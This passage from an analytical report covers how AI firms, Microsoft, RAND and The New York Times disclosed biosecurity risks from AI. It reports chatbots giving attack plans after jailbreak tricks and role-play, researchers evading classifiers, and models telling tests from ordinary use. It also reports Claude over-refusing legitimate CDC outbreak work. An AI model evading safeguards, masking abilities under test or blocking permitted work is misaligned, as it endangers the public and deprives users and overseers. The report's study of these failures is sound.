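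Some coverage avoided this mistake. Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent* quoted the company's caveat in full, and NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised OpenAI in *Risky Business* for acting without definitive evidence. Journalists had made the same mistake in September 2024, when OpenAI rated its o1 model a "medium" risk and they reported that the model meaningfully contributed to the danger of weapons. Two biosecurity researchers, in an article republished by Stuff, said that the system card described much more trivial help, such as finding one's way round a public database more quickly. In both years, far more people saw the one-word rating than its definition.

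Repetition has also made the rating less informative. OpenAI used almost identical wording for GPT-5, and in August 2026 it was still treating its newest models for everyday use as "High". A legislator who followed only the ratings would not have known that the models had improved a good deal in between.

Unlike an outsider, a company that publishes a warning in a system card can release the safeguard on the same day, so an attacker who reads about the model's abilities finds some of them already blocked. The MIT students who published their exercise in 2023, by contrast, had no power to fix anything. This advantage is smaller if the safeguard is weak or if a rival sells a similar model without it. OpenAI's card also included SecureBio's finding that the agent was better than earlier models at picking out the easiest ways to do great harm, which might encourage an attacker to use it.

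### Anthropic's two thresholds in 2026

By 2026 Anthropic had separate thresholds for two dangers that its earlier rating had combined: help with existing chemical and biological weapons, and help with new ones. It concluded that its models had reached the first threshold but not the second. The conclusion about the first was firmer than in May 2025, when the company could say only that it had not ruled out the danger. In a risk report, Anthropic listed its defences against the first danger, including live classifiers, later review of conversations, access limits, and payments to people who find faults.

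In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, published in September 2026, Anthropic wrote that its 2025 models had clearly been well below the level at which they could help a sophisticated user with dangerous research. For its current models, the evidence was "no longer certain". The company had therefore released the most capable of them, notably Claude Fable 5, with much wider restrictions on biological questions.

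Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 stronger protections in 2025 because it might help beginners, and later cited it as a model that could not meaningfully help experts. Both statements can be true, because an expert already knows most of what a beginner might learn from a chatbot. But a legislator who came across them separately could reasonably think the company had changed its mind.

### High test scores and an unsuccessful class of beginners

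SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, released in 2025, supports the companies' concern. It contains 322 questions, many with images, about problems that arise in virology laboratories. Expert virologists averaged about 22% on questions in their own specialities, even with access to the internet. OpenAI's o3 scored about 44% and outperformed 94% of the experts.

A randomized trial published in February 2026 tested whether novices could complete a core sequence of harmless laboratory tasks, a measure closer to what an attacker would need. Of the 153 participants, some worked with chatbots from mid-2025 and the others used only the internet. In the chatbot group, 5.2% completed the sequence, compared with 6.6% in the internet group.

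If the groups were about the same size, these percentages correspond to four and five people. By a rough calculation, the true difference could be anywhere from nine percentage points in favour of the internet to six in favour of the chatbots. A very large benefit from chatbots is therefore unlikely, but the trial could easily have missed a near doubling of a beginner's chance of finishing. The chatbot group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, although chance could explain those differences.

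The score and the trial's result are compatible because the Virology Capabilities Test compares a chatbot with an expert, while the trial compares a beginner who has a chatbot with a beginner who has the internet. A chatbot that outscores 94% of virologists on a written test may still be unable to turn its user into one. In the test, the question writer has already noticed the problem, described it clearly and included the relevant image. A beginner in a lab may not notice the problem, or may describe it badly and then be unable to judge the answer.

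Small gains at each step are also hard to detect by counting how many people finish a long task. Suppose a task has five steps and a beginner has a 50% chance of completing each one. The chance of completing all five is about 3%. If a chatbot raises the chance at each step to 55%, the overall chance rises to 5%, an improvement of more than half. But in a group of 77 people, that means about four successes instead of two or three, a difference too small for a trial of that size to detect reliably.

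The trial's participants used chatbots from mid-2025, and more capable ones were on sale by the time the results appeared, which is a further problem for a government deciding about current models. As of early October 2026, there seems to be no published laboratory trial of beginners using 2026 models. The trial is good evidence against claims that mid-2025 chatbots had already made laboratory work easy for anyone, but much weaker evidence about the models behind Anthropic's finding on its first threshold.

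### The evidence that stays secret

Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma": governments that act early may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for proof may leave people exposed. For biological weapons, the proof may never become public, because the law limits realistic tests and evaluators withhold some results.

Some of the secrecy is meant to protect the tests rather than to keep information from attackers, because a test stops working once a model has seen the answers, either in its training data or by searching for them during the test. OpenAI therefore kept its questions on practical know-how unpublished, and SecureBio keeps two of its tests private. As a result, outsiders often cannot inspect the questions that give the most reliable measurements. Bengio and colleagues add that models have become better at distinguishing tests from ordinary use, so a company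 could miss a dangerous ability even if it reported everything it found.

Much of the evidence is unavailable, and respected institutions have drawn different conclusions from what is available. The National Academies' report of March 2025 treated physical production as the bottleneck. A few months later, RAND's *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* argued that experts had exaggerated the importance of hands-on skill and that chatbots already on the market could guide a motivated person through difficult technical work. RAND had said the year before that language models did not increase the risk.

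The two reports of 2025 conflict less than their conclusions suggest. The National Academies concentrated on biological design tools and what they could create, while the RAND paper was about chatbots and people copying known methods. The RAND researchers relied on historical cases and their own conversations with chatbots, so they could show that a model gave useful guidance but not that a beginner could follow it. Most beginners in the 2026 trial failed, which supports the National Academies' conclusion about production. But about five people completed the sequence using only the internet, which gives some support to RAND's claim that lack of experience is not an absolute barrier.

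### Amodei's essay of January 2026

On 26 January 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *The Adolescence of Technology*, a 20,000-word essay about the dangers of AI, on his personal website. Fortune (2026) reported that it caused much excitement on social media, but noted that he had been warning about biological weapons for years. Much of the essay is about the future, including what Amodei calls "powerful AI", which would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, including biology.

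Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) printed a passage on biological attacks in which Amodei said that disturbed, unskilled people might gain the most from AI, and that their behaviour would be hard to predict. He thought an attack probably would not come as soon as one became widely possible, but he saw a serious risk of a major attack over a few years and among millions of people, with casualties "potentially in the millions or more".

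If a million people could carry out an attack, and each had a one-in-ten-million chance of doing so in a given year, the chance of an attack would be about 10% in any one year and about 40% over five years. If only 1,000 people could do it, the five-year chance would fall to about 0.05%. This argument depends on how many people could carry out an attack and how likely each is to do so, and nobody knows either number.

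The passage contained no methods and named no pathogens, so it posed very little data hazard. But Amodei mentioned an extra motive for attack that advances in biology might create. Legislators did not need to know about it to understand his argument, and it could conceivably interest someone who had not thought of it. The essay's political effect is hard to trace because it repeated a message he had been giving officials since 2023 and did not coincide with a particular decision.

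### The misuse report of September 2026

Anthropic's report of 10 September 2026 was a different kind of warning, because it described how people had really used its models. As far as Anthropic knew, no private company had ever before published evidence that its platform might have been misused for biological weapons. It gave five cases from 2026:

- A service that supplied AI models to life scientists asked Claude for help with a funding application for research that would make a virus more dangerous. The classifier blocked the request. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator was back within days, and Claude later helped to edit some of the research.
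- A researcher spent weeks planning experiments on a virus with pandemic potential. The classifiers on stronger models kept the work on Anthropic's weakest ones, which gave mostly clerical help.
- Another user had one of the company's strongest models draft a complete funding application for virus research in about an hour. The classifier let it through, because the stated aim was to weaken the virus.
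- Two further researchers worked on toxins, in projects that they described largely as medical. The classifier hardly interfered, because Anthropic had designed it to stop novices from making known weapons.

Anthropic did not claim that any of these scientists meant harm. It saw the cases as evidence that state-linked researchers were getting round its controls, not as a sign of an imminent attack. Jacob Klein, who leads the company's work on such threats, said in The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* that nobody had announced an evil plan "in a comic book kind of way". A separate search of 30 days of activity linked to hostile states' institutions had found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

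Anthropic withheld the researchers' names, institutions and countries. It said it was also withholding the biological agents and techniques, but it named the viruses or groups of viruses in the first three cases, outlined the purpose of some experiments, and explained why one virus might suit an attacker. News organisations then repeated several of the names. The technical details were too general to work from, so the remaining risk was mostly an attention hazard, which Anthropic could have avoided by calling each virus or group "a virus". The countries were also only partly hidden. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, carried an NBC News account that said Anthropic serves all but a few regions and listed three of the exceptions.

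Some of the coverage was careful, but several accounts were wrong in ways that matter for policy. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* stated that researchers had used the models to develop weapons, which Anthropic had not claimed. The headline of Leong (2026), *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude*, made the same error, although the article explained how hard it was to judge intent. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* kept the main caveats but misapplied one. Anthropic had written that laboratory-style evaluations show what a model can do but do not prove that anyone would use it for a weapon. CBS applied that remark to the five cases instead.

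The word "blocked" in many headlines made the safeguards sound more effective than they were. In three of the five cases, the classifier let the work through, and Anthropic ended it by banning accounts. The company said it banned the two toxin researchers because they were using Claude from places where it does not offer the service. Singh (2026), in *Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research*, was among the few to report that the operator in the first case had regained access. A reader who saw only that Anthropic had stopped everything might conclude that the existing safeguards were enough, but Anthropic itself concluded that classifiers alone were insufficient.

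Politicians responded within hours. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, said the country was relying on companies to voluntarily block weapons of mass destruction, and called on Congress to ban the use of AI to create biological or nuclear weapons. He and Senator Bernie Sanders had announced a broader proposal the week before, which would ban "superintelligent" AI and pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator existed. Casar therefore already wanted new laws before the report, which gave him a vivid example for his campaign.

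His demand also fitted the evidence badly, because a ban on using AI to make weapons would not have covered scientists whom Anthropic did not accuse of making any. Anthropic wanted checks on who its users are and where they work, records of what they do, and special access for researchers it trusts. It presented these as measures for AI companies to adopt and did not ask for a particular law, which may be why politicians proposed their own ideas. As of September, members of Congress had introduced several bills to halt or limit AI research, but none had become law (Combs, 2026, *AI has been misused for biological weapons research, surveillance and cyber attacks*).

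### Can the companies be believed?

AI companies know things about how people use their chatbots that nobody else does. Anthropic could see a researcher asking Claude to keep the descriptions in his progress reports deliberately vague, a request no government inspector would have seen. Anthropic argues that AI companies will increasingly have information about such work that even governments lack. If the companies said nothing, officials would have to regulate chatbots without knowing how people use them.

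AI companies also benefit from seeming to have built something powerful. Combs reports accusations that they spread panic to show off their models, and quotes a social media complaint that Anthropic keeps making claims nobody can verify. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*, noted that the company planned to sell shares to the public that autumn, and that one of its researchers had resigned two days earlier over the industry's conduct. A report about catching dangerous users could reassure investors and answer a critic, whether or not it made the public safer.

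One way to judge such claims is by what the company gives up to act on them. The ASL-3 classifiers use extra computing power and annoy some paying customers by refusing innocent questions. A company that only wanted attention could publish the warning without adding the safeguards. The most believable parts of the September report are those that embarrass Anthropic. The company disclosed that a banned operator came back within days, that the model wrote a full application in an hour, and that Claude had written much of the code the operator used to send sensitive requests to less restrictive models.

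Anthropic's report contains embarrassing admissions, but these can still serve the company's interests. The cases reflect well on Claude because they suggest that well-funded scientists will go to some trouble to use it, and that rivals' models are more permissive. They also support rules on identity checks and record-keeping, which a large company can afford more easily than a small one. These interests don't make the report untrue, but legislators should give more weight to what Anthropic observed than to what it recommends.

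People outside the companies share much of the concern. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) cites a survey of more than 100 national security experts, 70% of whom thought that AI meaningfully increased the risk of someone developing a biological weapon or would do so within two to three years. Many of these experts have presumably read the companies' warnings, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks.

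Independent review would help more than further opinions. Tom Inglesby, director of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, told Bettelheim and Owens that the public needs to know that the most powerful American models are being reviewed for serious security risks. AI companies now consult federal officials voluntarily. A government reviewer with the right clearance could read the secret test questions and the full records of the five cases, then say publicly whether this material supports the company's account, without naming a virus or a laboratory. The reviewer would still see only what the company had recorded and handed over, unless the law required more.

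## Microsoft's staged disclosure of a flaw in DNA screening

By autumn 2023, Microsoft researchers had found that AI tools could design potentially harmful sequences that DNA sellers' screening software often failed to flag. OpenAI and Anthropic can announce a danger and a safeguard on the same day because both concern their own product, but this software belonged to other companies. *Science* published the researchers' paper on 2 October 2025, after those companies had fixed most of the flaw.

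### Who heard about it, and when

Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, had wanted a case study for a workshop on AI and biosecurity. He and Bruce Wittmann, a scientist on his staff, first took the problem to the chief executives and chief scientists of two DNA companies, Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies, according to Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project*. *Preventing the next bioweapon* (2025), an article in MIT's student newspaper, The Tech, says they approached four. The most likely explanation is that two companies took part in the first test and four in the larger study that followed.

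A page on Horvitz's website, also called *The Paraphrase Project*, dates the first internal report to 27 October 2023. Microsoft says in a podcast that the researchers quietly shared it with a few trusted contacts, including some in government. Greg McKelvey, then the biosecurity lead at the president's National Security Council, came to the workshop carrying the paper. Horvitz told The Tech that McKelvey's advice was "You probably don't want to distribute this."

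The researchers still needed help from people who understood the software. One was Jake Beal of RTX BBN Technologies, which makes a screening program. He asked the group whom they could safely tell. They reasoned that anyone with the tools and expertise to repeat the experiment within a few hours was already close enough to the problem to be worth including. This was sensible, because hiding the flaw from someone who could find it that quickly gives little protection. But a skilled attacker would also meet this standard, so the group had to judge people's intentions too.

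For the next ten months they worked confidentially, following a custom from computer security in which a researcher who finds a flaw in a program tells its maker, and both keep quiet until users have a fix. Horvitz asked Microsoft's security staff how they handle such cases. The software makers changed their programs while he and Wittmann built tests to check whether the changes worked. The team then sent the fix to DNA companies around the world.

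Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, Horvitz's account of the episode, says that companies have adopted the patch globally but not how many have installed it. The industry's main association, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, has more than 40 members in ten countries, which makes it easy to contact much of the industry at once, though not every seller belongs.

Horvitz also calls the work a "two-year confidential project", which is only partly right. *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, a public preprint by Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, described the process, results and recommendations in December 2024, so the flaw's existence was secret for a little over a year. When journalists reported it as news in October 2025, anyone who followed the field could have known about it for ten months. The repair came before both publications, so this does not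 undermine the approach, but officials who want to copy it should know how long the secrecy lasted.

### What the journal agreed to leave out

Once the repair was in place, the authors spent weeks consulting government agencies, international biosecurity organisations and policy experts about how much to publish. Some wanted full transparency so that other scientists could reproduce and build on the work, while others wanted restraint. Science rejected the first manuscript because it was too vague for anyone to reproduce. This did not surprise Horvitz, who was trying to prevent the wrong people from reproducing the work.

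The authors then proposed staged access, and the journal accepted. The published paper reports the flaw and the repair, while the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit organisation, controls the withheld data and software. A researcher who wants them goes through these steps:

1. The researcher tells IBBIS who they are, where they work and what they want the material for.
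2. A committee of biosecurity experts decides whether the applicant is a legitimate scientist doing relevant work.
3. An approved applicant signs an agreement, including a promise not to pass the material on.
4. IBBIS releases material from the appropriate tier. The tiers run from low-risk summaries through sensitive technical data to the most important software.

The arrangement allows IBBIS to declassify material when the risk falls, and to hand its duties to another trusted organisation if it closes. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to fund the programme indefinitely. According to Horvitz, no leading scientific journal had formally endorsed such a system before.

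A similar arrangement would have let the US government's advisers offer a more practical compromise during the influenza dispute of 2011 and 2012, when nobody had a ready way to send the full papers to scientists who needed them.

Microsoft's publicity was less restrained. The company released a podcast, a feature and an interview for a general audience, and some of these named the substance in the first test. Legislators did not need that detail to understand why screening software had to be updated.

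### Can outsiders check the work?

Withholding data slows replication and puts it under someone else's control. A sceptical scientist can read the paper's argument but has to apply for the material needed to test it fully. That matters more than usual here because many of the people best placed to find a mistake worked on the project. The paper's 12 authors include employees of DNA companies and makers of screening software, as well as Tessa Alexanian, the technical lead at IBBIS. A critic who suspects that the repair works poorly must therefore apply to IBBIS, which helped to write the paper and received money from Microsoft to look after the data.

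None of this suggests IBBIS would refuse a fair request. Its staff know the subject, and qualified reviewers with no connection to such a small field would be hard to find. But the non-disclosure terms could also limit what a critic may publish, depending on how IBBIS words and enforces them. IBBIS could reassure outsiders by publishing how many requests it receives, how many it refuses and how long each decision takes.

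Delay would do the most harm in an emergency. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) examines a separate proposal to sort biological data into security levels, and suggests that the proposal might have restricted much of the early research data on the virus. Few people will urgently need the Microsoft data during an outbreak, but officials who want to extend staged access to data about diseases would need a way to approve many scientists within hours.

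WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows* reports that the updated software still missed a small fraction of the designs. Nobody made any of the proteins in a laboratory, so it is unclear how many would have been harmful. This also makes the repair harder to judge, because the researchers measured its success mainly on the designs they predicted were most likely to work. Arturo Casadevall, a microbiologist at Johns Hopkins University, told WBHM that laboratory tests would be a valuable check but that the treaties against biological weapons might rule them out.

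Casadevall approved of the project but wondered which flaws nobody had found yet. Horvitz also expects more flaws, according to Microsoft's *Researchers find — and help fix — a hidden biosecurity threat*. *Beyond sequence similarity* argues that screening needs a different basis, which would make the 2023 repair temporary.

James Diggans, who runs biosecurity at Twist and chairs the industry consortium, told WBHM that Twist had referred orders to law enforcement fewer than five times in ten years, and that the number of people trying to misuse DNA may be close to zero. He may be right, but the referrals are weak evidence for it, because a company can refer only the orders it notices. The Microsoft project was about orders that screening might miss.

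### When the same approach would fail

The Microsoft team could keep the flaw secret for a limited time because the software's makers could fix it. Everyone involved had a reason to stay quiet until the fix was in place and could speak afterward. If a researcher finds that a freely downloadable biological design tool can do something dangerous, its developer can take down the original but cannot recall the copies. Telling the developer in confidence would still be worthwhile, since the next version might be safer, but the old version would remain dangerous, so there would be no repair to wait for before publishing. Nor would there be one for a weakness in the human immune system, unless scientists could develop a vaccine or treatment.

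It also helped that so few people had to act. Suppose each organisation told about a flaw has a 1% chance of leaking it, independently of the others. If 40 organisations know, the chance that at least one leaks it is about 33%. If a researcher had to warn a separate developer for each of the 1,107 biological AI tools in Chan and colleagues' review, a leak would be almost certain. A fault in a single company's chatbot is probably the best candidate for this sort of disclosure, because only that company would need to be told.

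Alexanian, Beal and Lababidi explain in *Coordinating Vulnerability Disclosure for Biosecurity Sequence Screening Tools* that the flaws researchers usually study tend to affect several DNA screening programs at once, unlike typical flaws in computer security. A company that announced its own repair too early could therefore expose its competitors. The Sequence Biosecurity Risk Consortium (SBRC), which maintains a shared definition of the sequences that sellers should catch, has written data-sharing agreements to prevent this. Its members have already dealt with at least one other possible flaw, and it is setting up a permanent group to coordinate future responses.

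All of this requires an organisation that companies, scientists and governments trust, and that has enough money to keep going. Microsoft's endowment covers the data from one project. The SBRC, which IBBIS hosts, has had to appeal for donations. Its *Defining Dangerous DNA with the Sequence Biosecurity Risk Consortium* asks for between $162,500 and $539,800 for one more year of work. Those are small sums for the industry the SBRC serves, but a gap in funding could leave nobody to coordinate the response to the next flaw.

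Trust may be harder to obtain than money. A scientist in a country on bad terms with the United States might doubt that a committee connected with an American company would judge an application fairly. A government might also object if IBBIS approved that scientist. These problems are minor while the withheld material concerns a flaw that most sellers have repaired, but they would become serious if IBBIS held information about a danger with no defence.

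### Why the mirror-bacteria scientists told everyone

In December 2024, the same month as the Microsoft group's preprint, another group of scientists chose full publicity. They warned in Science that mirror bacteria, which were still hypothetical, could do extraordinary harm to people, animals and plants, and they explained their reasoning in a technical report of about 300 pages. They recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria unless compelling evidence emerged that the bacteria would be safe, and that funders refuse to pay for attempts.

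Confidentiality was useful to Microsoft because there was a product to repair and a short list of companies to contact, but this danger had neither. The people who could prevent the harm were the scientists who might one day try to build the organisms, along with those who fund and supervise them. They could be working in any country, and some of the scientists had not yet chosen their research topics. A private warning could not have reached them all, and those it missed could not have followed a norm they didn't know about.

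The authors also expected scientists and governments to have at least a decade's head start to agree on limits. If the Microsoft researchers had published in October 2023, an attacker might have been able to use the flaw immediately.

Publicity still carried a risk, because a government or group that had never heard of mirror bacteria could now learn that respected scientists considered them exceptionally dangerous. Publication may turn out to have been a mistake if the technical barriers fall much sooner than the authors expected, or if countries fail to agree on limits. The authors' strongest answer is that research was already moving toward mirror bacteria without any malicious intent, so well-meaning scientists could have created the danger if no one had warned them.

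The warning did start a wider discussion. Scientists met in Paris in June 2025 to debate the risks and possible limits. By October 2025, RAND listed mirror life among the emerging fields that its own disclosure rules needed to cover. These are signs that institutions took the subject seriously, though neither was a binding restriction on research.

### RAND's forms for deciding what to publish

Those rules came from *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from RAND's Meselson Center, which works on biological threats. The paper has not been peer reviewed. The centre wrote it mainly to govern its own publications, but hopes that other institutions will adapt it. It covers only information, so a laboratory that handles dangerous materials would need further rules.

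The process begins before project approval with a ten-question form, which usually takes the lead researcher less than half an hour to fill in. The researcher states whether the project might reveal a new information hazard or make a known one worse. If so, they describe the information, who might misuse it, how bad the harm could be and how to reduce the risk. The form also covers the project's benefits, including those unrelated to security that would be lost if the centre restricted the work.

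A second form has 16 questions and takes about an hour. The researcher completes it within eight weeks of the project's start, and no later than the halfway point, when the likely findings are clearer. For some questions, the researcher scores the likelihood of harm from 1 to 5. Others cover the consequences of harm, including whether anyone could prevent misuse, detect it early or trace who was responsible. "I don't know" is an acceptable answer to several of these. The team repeats both forms at the end, before publication, in case the project has produced something unexpected.

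The scores place the project in one of four groups:

| Risk group | Recommended action |
|---|---|
| Low | Do the research and publish without restrictions |
| Intermediate | Do the research, but publish without hazardous details such as methods or sensitive data |
| High | Do the research, but share the results only with selected people who need them |
| Critical | Do not do the research |

Suppose a plant scientist discovers that a seed exchange's software for catching mislabelled packets cannot recognise certain tomatoes. A prankster who knew which ones could send gardeners the wrong plants. On the first form, the scientist reports the hazard, names pranksters as the likely culprits and describes the harm as gardeners' disappointment that summer. The benefit is that this exchange and others could correct their software.

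On the second form, she scores the four questions about likelihood 2, 3, 3 and 4, an average of 3. Her scores for consequences are 1, 2, 2 and 3, an average of 2. A further adjustment in RAND's process leaves both averages unchanged in this case. They put the finding in the intermediate group, so she should disclose that the problem exists but leave out the list of tomatoes.

That is close to what Microsoft did, but the table leaves out the option of a temporary delay. If the exchange can update its software in a week, the scientist could wait a week and then publish everything. RAND describes its list of actions as a starting point, so the centre's leaders could choose to delay, but a hurried reader of the table might withhold the details permanently.

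The scoring is least reliable for rare catastrophes. According to the working paper, a 1% chance and a 0.01% chance can receive the same likelihood score. For an event that would harm a million people, the expected number of victims is 10,000 at the first probability and 100 at the second. RAND advises particular care with such cases and suggests calculating the expected harm directly. The mirror-bacteria warning would probably have needed this treatment, because the harm was far in the future but potentially enormous.

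The centre's leaders make the final decision with the lead researcher. For difficult cases they can consult a review board of internal and outside experts, but the board only advises. This process is quicker than sending every paper to a government committee, and it keeps sensitive findings among fewer people. One expert whom RAND consulted warned that information is very hard to control once the government has it. The drawback is that an organisation with an interest in publishing, or in avoiding embarrassment, judges its own work.

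The process also depends on researchers recognising hazards. If the lead researcher answers "no" to the opening question and the leaders agree, the rest of that form is unnecessary. Before the Spiez Laboratory invited them, the drug-company scientists who later looked for toxic molecules would probably have answered "no" in good faith.

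## The New York Times transcripts of April 2026

On 29 April 2026, The New York Times reported on more than a dozen conversations in which chatbots had answered questions about biological weapons. The chatbot companies already knew about the conversations and had tightened some safeguards, but some of the weaknesses remained. Legislators and the public learned of them on the same day as potential attackers. Microsoft's researchers, by contrast, waited to publish until software makers had repaired most of the flaw.

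### The scientists and their transcripts

The reporter, Gabriel Dance, got the conversations from scientists, some of whom AI companies had hired to look for catastrophic risks in their products. David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist who has advised the federal government on biological threats, described testing a chatbot the previous summer, before its release. It gave him a plan for an attack with many casualties, including steps he had not asked about. The company then added some safeguards, but he thought they were insufficient.

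Kevin Esvelt, who prepared the test tubes for the White House briefing in 2023, shared transcripts of conversations with OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude. A scientist in the Midwest, who stayed anonymous because he feared professional reprisals, asked a Google research tool how to make a virus that once caused a pandemic. The tool produced 8,000 words of instructions, which he said contained errors but could still have significantly helped someone with bad intentions.

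The newspaper also tested some products itself, and used a standard trick to get ChatGPT to discuss the virus from the White House briefing. Esvelt said that Anthropic had adjusted Claude's filters to block questions about one particular threat, but the newspaper still got detailed answers from another Anthropic model.

The newspaper then showed the transcripts to seven experts in virology and biosecurity. Moritz Hanke of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security called some of the proposed strategies "remarkably creative and realistic". Jens Kuhn, a bioweapons expert, thought the logistical advice could help skilled biologists refine a plan, because experienced attackers may find it harder to turn a virus into a weapon than to make it. Dance did not name all seven experts or report how each rated the transcripts, so readers can't tell whether Hanke's opinion was typical.

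Outside experts reviewed the transcripts, which makes them better evidence than the MIT classroom exercise. But the scientists chose which conversations to share, and the article does not give the number they tried. Fifteen alarming answers would mean a failure rate of 50% if they came from 30 attempts, but 1.5% if they came from 1,000. Even the lower rate would not be reassuring, because someone who made 50 independent attempts would have about an even chance of getting at least one such answer. Still, without knowing the rate, nobody can check later whether the safeguards have improved.

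Dance also reported no comparison with a search engine, so the transcripts, like the MIT exercise, are weak evidence of uplift.

### What the newspaper withheld

Relman asked the newspaper to leave out the pathogen's name and other specifics because he feared they might inspire an attack. Esvelt judged some of his other conversations too dangerous to share. The published text does not contain enough information for anyone to carry out an attack.

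Relman also declined to name the chatbot, because he had signed a confidentiality agreement with its maker. This mainly protected the company, whereas withholding the pathogen's name protected the public. Without the company's name, readers could not put pressure on it, and legislators would not have known which company to ask about the inadequate safeguards.

Dance was less strict about ideas than about technical data. He described one way of spreading a biological agent, the kinds of industry an attacker might harm, and the starting point for a new toxin. He also mentioned some of the roles Esvelt plays to get answers. None of this is a protocol, but it could still be an idea hazard.

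Dance reported that Esvelt and other scientists worried that news articles could give attackers a road map, but hoped that public scrutiny would encourage companies to make their products safer. Esvelt argued that companies can't fix problems unless an expert warns them. That is a reason to warn the companies, which he could do privately, since he has consulted for OpenAI and Anthropic. The case for warning the public as well depends on private warnings having failed, and Relman's experience gives that case some support.

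Esvelt also asked that AI companies block a wider range of biological information and share it only with approved users.

### The companies' replies and the sceptics

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic said they were constantly improving their systems, and that the conversations lacked the detail someone would need to cause harm. Google's biologists had reviewed Esvelt's conversations with Gemini and concluded that the information was public and harmless. Google added that those conversations involved an earlier model, and that its newest models would no longer answer the "more serious" questions, including the request for virus instructions. But Dance cited a new report that Google's latest model was worse than other leading chatbots at refusing high-risk biological questions.

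In one of Esvelt's conversations, ChatGPT refused a request because the answer would be too easy to misuse, then provided something very similar. OpenAI replied that the example did not meaningfully increase anyone's ability to cause harm. That may be true, but the safeguard still failed by the standard ChatGPT had given for refusing.

Alexandra Sanderford, a safety leader at Anthropic, said there was "an enormous difference" between plausible text and what someone would need to act. She said the company had kept older models available for some blocked questions because they were less likely to produce harmful information. Refusing too many harmless questions can also hinder legitimate work. Digi.no's *KI-chatboter blir lurt til å gi oppskrifter på biologiske våpen* (2026), a Norwegian account of a later Wall Street Journal investigation, reports that the CDC, the American public health agency,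 had trouble using Claude to trace a virus outbreak on a cruise ship because Claude refused questions containing the word "pathogen".

Sceptics told the newspaper that chatbots repeat what is already online and that making a deadly virus takes years of practice. Gustavo Palacios, a virus expert at Mount Sinai in New York, compared this to an amateur trying to take apart a Swiss watch and put it back together. The randomized trial published in February, in which most beginners failed with or without a chatbot, supports his view. But Palacios, like Kuhn, was concerned about experienced people using AI.

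Dozens of experts had told Dance that AI was one of several technologies that had increased the risk by allowing more people to cause harm. Kuhn and Palacios suggest a somewhat different problem, in which AI mainly helps people who already have training. Esvelt's proposal for approved users fits that problem better than a filter designed to stop beginners, if someone vets the users carefully.

The New York Times disclosed that it is suing OpenAI for alleged copyright infringement. OpenAI denies the claim. The lawsuit gave OpenAI's defenders an easy reason to dismiss the transcripts, though it doesn't make them less genuine.

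### An arrest in India

The article gave only one example of a suspected attacker, a 35-year-old doctor in India. Dance wrote that police in Gujarat had arrested him "in August", presumably 2025, and accused him of plotting an attack for the Islamic State group and trying to extract a toxin. A lead investigator told the newspaper that the doctor had sought advice from ChatGPT and AI-powered Google searches. OpenAI replied that, judging by public reports, he had looked for information already online. Google said it did not know enough to comment.

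If the investigator is right, a doctor accused of planning an attack used ordinary AI products to prepare for it, though the newspaper did not report a conviction. Dance did not report the doctor's questions or the answers he received, so it is unclear whether the advice was correct or helped him more than a textbook would have. The case is also weak evidence about beginners, because he had medical training, and about pandemics, because a toxin does not spread from person to person.

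The case also does not show whether publicity is dangerous. The suspect was arrested before the article was published, and nothing in the newspaper's account indicates that a warning about AI gave him the idea. Search engines now often include AI-written answers, so investigators will probably find that many suspects have consulted AI without meaning to. If a court released his chat records, specialists could compare the AI's answers with ordinary search results.

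### How other outlets retold the story

The story spread quickly. In Argentina, La Nación published a Spanish translation, *Bots de IA le explicaron a científicos cómo fabricar armas biológicas*, on the same day. SFist, a San Francisco news site, published a summary that included the companies' replies and the point that an attack would still require significant expertise. La Tercera's *Qué se sabe de los bots de IA*, from Chile, also included both. Ynetnews' *AI chatbots showed scientists how to make biological weapons, NYT reports* put the companies' denial directly under the headline.

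Other versions changed the story:

- LiFO's *Τα AI chatbots μπορούν να περιγράψουν πώς φτιάχνονται βιολογικά όπλα* told Greek readers that scientists had shared dozens of conversations, when the newspaper had claimed more than a dozen. One of its headings called the information secret, although the text below said that much of it was on the internet.
- Newser's *On This AI Front, 'Very Large Potential for Destruction'* (2026) carried the headline "Chatbots Are Quietly Teaching How to Build Bioweapons". The scientists had been testing the chatbots deliberately, and Dance had not shown that anyone learned to build a weapon.
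- *Experts warn of chatbot cunning in biological weapon tests*, on the trade site Techstrong, began by claiming that chatbots had "bypassed safety protocols", as if the software had done this by itself. In the newspaper's own test, a person had bypassed them.
- The website of the MIT Media Lab, at Esvelt's university, published an extract from Dance's *A.I. Bots Told Scientists How to Make Biological Weapons*. It kept the most vivid examples and left out the companies' replies and the sceptics.

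Shortened versions also reached places where officials might look for evidence. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a database of AI incidents. Its entry, *AI Chatbots Provide Instructions for Creating Biological Weapons* (2026), opens with an AI-generated summary which states that chatbots had given scientists "detailed, step-by-step instructions" but omits the errors and the dispute over whether the instructions would work. Campaigners were similarly selective. *How to solve AI biosecurity*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, opens with the White House test tubes and then quotes one of the article's most alarming passages.

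Dance never published the name of Relman's pathogen, so people retelling the story could not reveal it. The ideas he did publish appeared in several languages within days, sometimes without the caveats. An editor deciding whether to include a detail should therefore assume that many people will read it without the surrounding explanation.

### What companies and legislators did next

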